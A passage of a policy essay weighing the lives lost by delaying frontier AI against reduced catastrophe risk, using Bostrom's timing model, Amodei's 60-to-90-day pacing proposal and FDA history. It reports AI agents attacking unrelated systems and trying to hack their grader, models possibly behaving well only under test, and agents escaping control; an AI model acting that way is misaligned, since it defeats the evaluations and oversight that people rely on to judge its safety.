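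Koller, however, does not think reasoning alone will fix this. She thinks medicine lacks measurements of human biology, and that without them AI may mostly produce failures faster. This seems to be the main point in dispute. Holding back the smartest models could do real harm if medicine lacks insight, as Amodei's CRISPR example suggests. But if the shortage is of data, a few more months with the current models would make little difference, and a government could help more by paying for the measurements.

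The length of the delay also matters. During a wait of 60 to 90 days, scientists would still have their existing general models and would not have to rely on narrow tools. A ban lasting decades would eliminate nearly all the benefit of general AI unless narrow systems could replace it, and nobody has shown that they could.

A government could make a medical exemption for frontier models by letting only approved hospitals and laboratories use them. This would make the models harder for criminals to misuse, but it would not remove the risk of a model escaping human control, because a company would still have to build the model before any biologist could use it.

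## How much safety a delay would buy

When the FDA requires a drug trial, patients wait longer for the drug, but the trial compares treated patients with a control group and has error rates that researchers fix in advance. People who want to delay AI hope to reduce catastrophe risk, the probability that advanced AI kills all or most people. Nobody can run a controlled trial to test whether a delay would do this, because there is no second world to serve as the control group.

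Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, distinguishes three abilities in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026): holding AI back, building it safely, and telling how dangerous it is. A delay only holds AI back. It reduces the risk if people use the time to make the systems safer or to find out which ones they should not launch.

### The break-even point

The break-even point for Barnett's argument was a reduction of about 0.8 percentage points in the risk for each year of delay, if AI would otherwise have prevented every death. Dividing the deaths by the 8.2 billion people alive gives a slightly more exact figure, and the break-even for shorter delays:

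| Delay | Deaths at most | Reduction needed, upper limit | Reduction needed, middle case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 10.2 million | 0.12 points | 0.009 points |
| 90 days | 15.3 million | 0.19 points | 0.014 points |
| One year | 62 million | 0.76 points | 0.06 points |

In the middle case, described earlier, AI medicine would prevent a quarter of deaths, and patients would get it later by 30% of the length of the delay.

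These reductions are small if the risk is large. If the risk is 10%, removing about a thirteenth of it would offset the highest possible toll of a year's delay. If the risk is only 0.5%, even removing all of it would not offset that toll, though it could still offset the toll in the middle case.

Other dangers raise the break-even a little. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that a delay leaves humanity exposed for longer to threats that superintelligence might remove. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural threats hardly matter, since they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity in a century. War and engineered viruses are probably more dangerous. If they added 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk a year, the one-year break-even would rise from 0.76 to 0.86 points.

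McAleese also guessed how quickly safety research reduces the risk. He put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if someone had built superintelligence in 2022, and assumed that researchers would need about 50 years to bring it close to zero, or one percentage point a year. At that rate, the benefit of a delay would just offset its highest possible toll, and would be about 17 times the toll in the middle case. But he called these estimates very uncertain, and they predate the systems that safety researchers now study.

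### Bostrom's timing model

A steady one point a year is a crude assumption, because safety work should remove less risk as less remains. Bostrom allows for this in his model of when to launch superintelligence. It has four inputs:

- *m₀* is the share of people who die each year before the launch.
- *m₁* is the share who die each year after a successful launch.
- *p₀* is the risk that a launch today would kill everyone.
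- *g* is the fraction of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year, so after *t* years the risk is *p(t) = p₀ × (1 − g)ᵗ*.

If the launch happens after *t* years, the average person alive today can expect to live for another

*(1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t)) ÷ m₁* years.

The first part is the time people live during the wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the average length of life afterward. Bostrom sets *m₁* at 1/1,400, which makes that average the same 1,400 years as in his launch-or-never test.

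Waiting improves the second part by lowering the risk, but more people die before the launch. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to *(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)*, where *r = −ln(1 − g)*. If the risk is already that low, launching at once is best under the model. This is the same break-even as before, because it means waiting as long as another year of safety work would save more people than would die in that year.

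Here are Bostrom's results for a starting risk of 50%, with the remaining risk worked out from the formula:

| Share of the risk removed each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |
| 99% | 1 year | 0.5% |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favor an early launch. If progress cuts the remaining risk by 1% a year, the first year of waiting removes only half a percentage point, too little to justify the deaths during the delay. At 99% a year, almost all the risk is gone within a year, so further delay gains little. Intermediate rates justify the longest waits, because each year removes a worthwhile amount of risk and still leaves plenty to remove the next year.

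### A death rate that is too high for short delays

Bostrom sets *m₀* at 1/40 because the average person alive today has about 40 years left. He also assumes this rate is constant, so 2.5% of people die in each year of the wait, or about 205 million in the first year. The real figure is 62 million, or 0.76%, because most people are young or middle-aged and will survive the next decade. His model therefore overstates deaths in the first years of a delay by a factor of about three.

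Putting the real rate into the same formula changes some of the answers a lot:

| Starting risk | Share removed each year | Best wait at 2.5% | Best wait at 0.76% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 20 years |

If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, launching immediately is best only when the risk is 6% or less, down from 19%. The longest waits in the last column are somewhat too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. But the correction clearly matters for someone who puts the risk at 10% or 20%.

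It matters less if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, because even people who survive the wait would then lose something by waiting. If life would be twice as good and each year counts 3% less than the one before, the highest risk that would justify an immediate launch falls from 25% to 16%.

The correction probably also matters less in Bostrom's more detailed model, where safety progress speeds up and then slows down. In that model, he tried cutting the death rate to 1/1,400 once a system was ready to launch. With the same 3% discount, the best pauses got longer, but not dramatically, partly because most of the safety gains came early.

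Better medicine could also make waiting less deadly. Bostrom imagines that the rate at which people decline with age falls by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. Narrow medical AI that worked very well would therefore strengthen the case for delaying superintelligence.

Häggström objects that the model ignores what people want. He thinks most people would reject even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but if he is right, many people would want a much longer wait than any in these tables.

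### Why the timing of a pause matters

In the more detailed model, Bostrom expects moderate progress on safety until someone has a system that is ready to launch. Progress is then very rapid for a few weeks or months, because researchers can study the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use it in their work. He expects progress to stay fast for about another year, return to roughly the earlier pace for several years, and then slow to very little. The best pause in this model often begins once the system exists and lasts months or a few years. In some cases it is worth hurrying to reach that point.

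These rates are assumptions, but the idea that safety researchers need capable systems to work on has some support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because studying the models of the time to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He says current models can teach researchers a great deal about how AI goes wrong.

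If a delay starts only once the system exists, someone could steal the system. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, warns that a company's security may be too weak to protect a model that is too dangerous to release. He compares the plan to driving toward a cliff and braking only at the edge. The plan also depends on builders stopping once they reach a dangerous system, when competition will be fiercest.

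### What safety tests can show

Safety work can also reveal how dangerous a system is. Bostrom's testing model starts with a system whose risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. Its developers test it each time they cut the risk by another 20%. The chance of failing a test equals the risk at that moment, so a system with a 20% risk of killing everyone passes four times out of five.

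Even a test this weak is informative. Before any testing, the average risk is 50%. One pass lowers it to about 20%, and a second lowers it to about 12%, not counting any safety improvements made between the tests. One failure raises it to about 80%. The best policy is therefore to launch sooner after repeated passes and later after repeated failures. This does better than any fixed date, provided the people in charge obey the results.

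The rule depends on dangerous systems failing more often than safe ones. But an AI system, unlike a pill, might behave better because it is in a trial. Häggström cites growing evidence, some of it from Anthropic, that current models are beginning to show the kind of situational awareness that could let them hide bad intentions. If a dangerous system could pass as often as a safe one, the average risk would stay at 50% no matter how many trials were passed.

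This problem has already come up in practice. Amodei describes a 2026 incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the "grader" that was evaluating them. A passing grade is nearly worthless if the agent can alter it. Amodei says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

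But the incident also gave people good evidence of danger and helped persuade Amodei that AI development should slow down. Tests seem better at exposing a dangerous system than at showing that a system is safe. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe, and that assessments may fail to find strong evidence of risk even when the risk is high. He doesn't give a measured error rate for these assessments, and the lack of one is part of his complaint.

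The risk reductions in the break-even table are too small to measure directly. Researchers would need more than a million launches in each group to tell a 10% risk from a 9.88% risk with a drug trial's usual error rates. Any claim that a 60-day delay did more good than harm will therefore rest on judgment about indirect signs, such as whether models attack their graders less often.

### The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days

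*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out Amodei's proposal to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. The wait is meant to stop AI from building its own successors faster than people can understand or control them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, recently found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

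The rule restricts only one use of the new model. Biologists could still use the model during the wait, so patients would lose out mainly because later models would be delayed.

Each new generation of models would have to wait, so the delays would add up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that superintelligence would arrive only about four months later in total, because companies would continue their research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, similarly expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to postpone the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The two estimates are not independent, since both use forecasting models from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown.

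A total delay of 126 days would lead to at most 21 million deaths, so reducing catastrophe risk by 0.26 percentage points would be enough to offset them. In the middle case, about 0.02 points would be enough. That seems achievable if the risk is anywhere near 10% and companies use the time well.

The break-even reduction in risk is much smaller than the one Amodei hoped for. In September he wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If two extra years cut it from 10% to 5%, each year would remove 2.5 percentage points, over three times the highest break-even figure. But as Gould and Bostock point out, his proposal would not provide an extra year.

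Anthropic has so far committed to a wait of only 14 days, which Gould and Bostock expect to delay superintelligence by 37 days if it applies throughout. The company has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said the postponement helped the company move staff to security work and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That is evidence that companies can use extra time well, but the number of issues fixed does not measure how much the risk of catastrophe fell.

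Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day delay almost absurdly short. He wants Anthropic to stop, whatever its competitors do. His objection makes sense if the risk is as high as he believes, but it does not show that a short delay loses more lives than it saves. Cutting the risk by 0.08 percentage points would be enough for even a 37-day delay to save as many lives as it loses.

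### How a pause could fail

The most familiar objection to a delay is that development would move elsewhere, perhaps to a less careful country. China would then gain on the United States, and the world would lose time without becoming safer. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American models and could steal American methods. Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

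Both replies work better for short delays than for long ones. Westover puts the American lead at several months. If China did not slow down, a four-month delay could use up much of that lead, and a delay of several years would exceed it. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and accepts that this probably requires an agreement with China. Bostrom warns that under such an agreement, countries might cheat in secret or accuse each other of cheating, and enforcement might require a worrying amount of government power.

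Another objection is that computing power and better algorithms would accumulate during a pause. When the pause ended, companies could use them all at once, and AI might advance more suddenly than if nobody had paused. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls halting and then resuming from a worse position a blunder, though he is more sympathetic to controlling the speed of progress. A waiting period causes less of this problem than a full halt because research continues and people can adapt to each new model.

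In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose requiring companies to shift most of their chips from improving AI to serving customers and doing safety research. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would gain about a year, which they think is probably not enough. The chips would still do useful work during the cap, possibly including medical research, but a company could switch them back as soon as it ended.

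Rules can also become a formality. If a company must convince auditors that its model is safe, and nobody knows what a convincing case looks like, Westover expects commercial pressure to prevail and the company to continue as before, with the auditors' approval. Patients would then suffer from the delay with almost no gain in safety. Bostrom notes that a pause could also do harm by coming too early, because people might conclude that it had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would do more good.

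Westover therefore prefers limits that do not depend on anyone's judgment of a particular model, such as a ban on using models less than six months old for AI research. Auditors can check a model's age much more easily than its safety. But a fixed wait delays safe models as long as dangerous ones, and the dangerous ones can still be used once it ends. Bostrom's testing model suggests that it is better to respond to test results, as long as the tests are informative enough to act on.

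Amodei's proposal combines the two by setting a fixed minimum wait that an agency could extend. Officials could lengthen the wait after a bad test result but could not shorten the minimum after a good one, which seems sensible while tests are better at revealing danger than at proving safety. They would still have to decide when to stop extending the wait without a reliable test of whether the model is safe.

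## Whether the bias toward caution found in drug regulators exists for AI

An official who can keep extending a delay may do so to avoid blame. Tabarrok saw this incentive behind the FDA's "invisible graveyard". An agency in charge of AI might therefore keep delaying systems after they had become safe enough to launch.

Suppose a drug will kill 1,000 people if it is harmful and save 1,000 if it is good. An official who cares equally about all of them should approve it whenever the chance of harm is below 50%. An official who mainly wants to avoid blame, and expects ten times as much for each death from approval as for each death from delay, will approve it only if that chance is below one in eleven, or about 9%. If the official instead expects ten times as much blame for each death from delay, the limit rises to 91%, so the direction of the bias depends on which deaths people notice.

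### What Congress taught the FDA

In 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, told senators that the agency could not find one congressional hearing in its history that had investigated a failure to approve a new drug. Hearings criticizing approvals had been so frequent in the previous ten years that the agency had not tried to count them. Schmidt thought the message to his staff "could not be clearer". Seidman partly explains the imbalance by citing a congressional aide, who told him that there was no point in holding a hearing unless the press would cover it, and injured patients attract the press.

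Schmidt was defending his agency and may have overstated the case a little. Wardell testified about drug lag later in the same hearings. Nelson's subcommittee had debated Peltzman's evidence the year before, though its staff saw that as a chance to refute the critics. Seidman also notes that congressional interest seems to have helped the Parkinson's drug L-dopa win approval.

The hearings show what Congress paid attention to but don't directly show how officials responded. One FDA official, however, admitted that the agency consulted outside advisers partly to share the responsibility, which he said was "too heavy for a government agency to bear alone".

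### Identified and statistical victims

Seidman thinks Congress, like most people, favors victims it can see. He notes that people will spend almost anything to rescue a trapped miner, but far less per life saved on safety improvements. The economist Thomas Schelling had made a similar point in 1968. He observed that people will send money to save one particular sick girl, but few will mind if a tax cut makes hospitals slightly worse and a few more patients die.

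The psychological evidence for this is weaker than its fame suggests. In a 2007 experiment, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic gave people $5 and asked for a donation to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about a seven-year-old girl named Rokia gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics gave $1.14. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the study in 2023 and found no such difference.

Officials may fear blame even if the effect on donors is small, because they can be blamed whenever someone can trace a death to their decision. Nobody could have identified thalidomide's victims before it went on sale, but afterward their parents could tell which drug was responsible. Vioxx probably killed tens of thousands of people, but they looked like ordinary heart patients, so their deaths were hard to trace to the drug. The bias toward caution should therefore be strongest for drugs with strange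 and conspicuous side effects, and much weaker for drugs that make a common illness slightly more common.

### Pressure to approve

Drug companies know which of their products are awaiting approval, and they complain about delays. When Senator Kennedy suggested that the FDA was caught between industry and consumer groups, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader replied that the pressure from industry was a thousand times greater. Nader was exaggerating, but officials did sometimes lean toward approval. In the early 1970s, the agency's new managers moved skeptical medical officers out of their jobs. A government investigation released in 1977 found that the managers had used improper and in some cases unlawful methods, but it did not find that industry controlled the agency. The managers, appointed under President Nixon, believed that the FDA should approve drugs more readily.

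This is awkward for a simple theory of incentives. Congress was attacking approvals throughout those years, and the managers made approval easier anyway.

AIDS changed the incentives by making the victims of delay visible. People with AIDS often knew that they would die within a few years, knew the names of the experimental drugs, and were young enough to organize. In October 1988, more than 1,000 patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters, according to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*. Some carried cardboard tombstones on which they blamed the agency for the deaths.

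Ten days later the agency published rules to speed up drugs for life-threatening diseases. It had begun work on them before the protest, so the protest was not their only cause. The agency had also moved fast on AZT, the first effective AIDS drug. It approved AZT in March 1987, less than four months after the application, because 19 patients on the placebo had died in the main trial and only one on the drug. But the campaign as a whole clearly mattered, and the accelerated approval pathway followed in 1992.

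Other patients learned from it. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter found in a 2002 paper that the FDA approved drugs faster when the disease got more press coverage and had a richer patient organization. In 2018 Congress passed a law to let dying patients try unapproved drugs, and named it after four patients. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after patient groups had campaigned for it, even though none of the agency's outside advisers had voted that the main trial was good evidence that the drug worked.

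Patients do not always push for speed. In 1994 some AIDS activists asked the FDA to demand a larger trial before approving saquinavir, a new type of AIDS drug, because they feared nobody would otherwise learn how well it worked. Still, the bias toward caution that Schmidt described seems to have weakened a lot, at least for diseases whose patients are organized. It probably remains for rare or obscure diseases, and for drugs that nobody outside the company developing them has heard of.

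### Who would notice the victims of AI policy

The same test can be applied to the people whom an AI policy might harm.

| Who dies | Can anyone name them beforehand? | Can anyone trace the death to the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Patients harmed by a drug | No | Often, if the side effect is unusual |
| AIDS patients waiting for a drug in 1988 | Yes | Sometimes |
| Patients who miss a cure because AI was delayed | Only as people with the disease | Hardly ever |
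| Victims of a limited AI accident | No | Usually |
| Everyone, in an AI catastrophe | Yes, but only as "everyone" | Nobody is left to do it |

Patients harmed by delaying AI are even less visible than the victims of drug lag. An AIDS patient in 1988 could demand a particular drug, but a woman with pancreatic cancer today cannot demand a cure that an AI model might have helped someone find, and her doctor could never show that the delay killed her. This supports the critics of delay, because an official who cared only about avoiding blame would ignore her.

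But that official would also ignore extinction, because no one would be left to report it or hold a hearing. The official would die too, which is a real deterrent, but a selfish person would weigh only their own life, and perhaps their family's, against the rewards of approval. Until the disaster happens, its victims are as hypothetical as the patients who miss a cure. Seidman noted that the preference for identified victims leads to too little protection when the people at risk cannot be named, as with mine safety, and catastrophe risk fits that description well.

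After a limited accident, by contrast, such as an AI agent shutting down a hospital's computers, people would know whom to blame, and an official who had approved the agent would have reason to be stricter next time. That may lead to rules against the kinds of accidents that make the news, but not necessarily to rules against a system that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave.

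The people who decide whether to release a frontier model mostly work for the company that built it. The company gains customers and investment from a release, and bears only a small part of any harm to the public. A drug company has similar incentives, but the FDA can block the sale of its drug. As of December 2026, a company does not need approval from any US agency to release a frontier model.

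### Washington in 2026

Events in 2026 suggest that politicians don't have a strong bias toward caution about AI. After Hassett said in May that the government might require models to be proven safe like drugs, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, promised to empower innovators instead of bureaucracy. In June President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says that the order sets up a voluntary system for giving the government early access to the most advanced models, and that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing or pre-clearance. Some people involved had wanted the testing to be mandatory. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who said that the investor David Sacks, an informal adviser to Trump,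 got it made voluntary and cut the testing window to 30 days.

The administration then restricted some models anyway. It asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and by July it was deciding which organizations could use new frontier models, according to two people cited in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that it approves releases. The restrictions look like caution, mostly about hacking, but unlike drug lag, they were not met with silence. *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) describes swift opposition. A company that cannot sell a finished model notices at once, as do the customers expecting it.

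Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, says in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress has mostly erred by doing nothing. He says lawmakers let social media companies regulate themselves and are in danger of doing the same with AI. Schiff had been hearing about the threat to humanity for years, but he wrote this in September, after researchers had lost control of AI agents. So visible accidents seem to make politicians more cautious about AI, as they did with drugs, and to have much more effect than years of warnings about unnamed future victims.

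Industry pressure also exists, even from a company that asks for regulation. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before Congress and might have made it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. The article is an opinion piece, and Amodei called for a mandatory waiting period the next month, but the draft is still an example of a company helping to write the rules meant to restrain it.

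Voluntary promises have filled some of the gap. In September six companies signed an accord with the White House on safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). They have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). An auditor can report a problem, but only the company or a government with legal power can hold the model back.

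### The dispute over an "FDA for AI"

Delay is only one of the critics' objections. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that large companies can afford lawyers and withstand delays, while start-ups, universities and open-source developers cannot, and that a license for software that produces speech may be unconstitutional. It recommends that the government rely instead on voluntary testing, shared information and quick responses to specific threats, and that any safety evaluation count the benefits that a delay postpones.

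The cost of an application matters less to a company with billions in revenue than to a smaller developer. A rule that applied only to the most expensive models would avoid much of this problem, because few start-ups or universities can afford to train one.

Supporters see approval as a way to get evidence. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, argues that the FDA's greatest achievement may be the information it forces companies to produce. Drug makers must run studies and hand over large amounts of internal documentation. The agency does its own analysis, which sometimes contradicts the companies' analysis, and publishes much of the result. AI companies have reasons to withhold this kind of information. When the law requires little evidence, companies may offer little, as Merrell did with a thalidomide application that rested largely on testimonials.

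If a regulator can block a release, a company cannot earn anything until its evidence is good enough, so it will try much harder to produce that evidence than if a law only required the same documents. The evidence will also arrive before the harm. The AI Now Institute accepts that giving a regulator this power would make development slower and more expensive.

It also calls for companies to show what their systems are good for, as the 1962 amendments required drug makers to do. This is harder for AI, because a trial can check a drug maker's claim that a pill lowers blood pressure, but the maker of a general-purpose model seldom claims anything so specific. The two sides are closer on this point than they appear, because the critics want the benefits lost to a delay to be counted, and that requires evidence of what those benefits are.

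Carpenter has considered the question directly with Carson Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a rule that makes a government license depend on a minimum of experiments, and conclude that a simple copy of it would suit frontier AI badly, for four reasons:

- It is hard to say what the product is. A pill stays the same after approval, but developers keep modifying a model and building it into other software.
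- Nobody knows the probabilities of the worst harms, or even what all of them are, so it is unclear what the experiments should measure.
- The harm can spread beyond the user.
- Many different people build, adapt and run an AI system, so it is unclear who should apply for the license.

The third reason may support strict control in general, but it makes a trial on a few hundred users much less informative. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, and they expect better tests and experience with milder rules to solve some of these problems. That seems right, though it assumes that milder rules will last long enough for people to learn from them before anyone builds a dangerous system.

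### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals, none of them law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe the differences:

| | Before release | Who tests the model |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | The developer needs the government's approval | Independent organizations |
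| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Independent organizations |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, a draft) | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it | Government evaluators inside the company |

The MONITOR Act copies the most important feature of the 1962 amendments, since officials would have to approve a model before it could go on sale. Hashim and colleagues think the act would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. The SAFE AI Act's power to block a release is closer to the 1938 rule, under which a drug went on sale unless officials objected.

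The SAFE AI Act also covers models that a company uses only internally, and would let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. These provisions resemble the part of the 1962 law that put human testing under supervision. Thalidomide harmed Americans who received it under the testing exemption, before any approval, and an AI system could likewise escape control before its developer tried to sell it. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months. None of the three bills, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, has an equivalent of the 1962 law's efficacy requirement.

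An approval law could create a bias toward caution that AI policy has so far lacked. If officials had to approve each model, people would blame them for any approved model that did visible damage, but not for a cure that came a year late. Companies would push back, as they did in June, and so might the White House. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing center, which is meant to be independent, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. An administration could use that kind of access to hurry examiners if it wanted a model released, or to slow them down if it feared a scandal.
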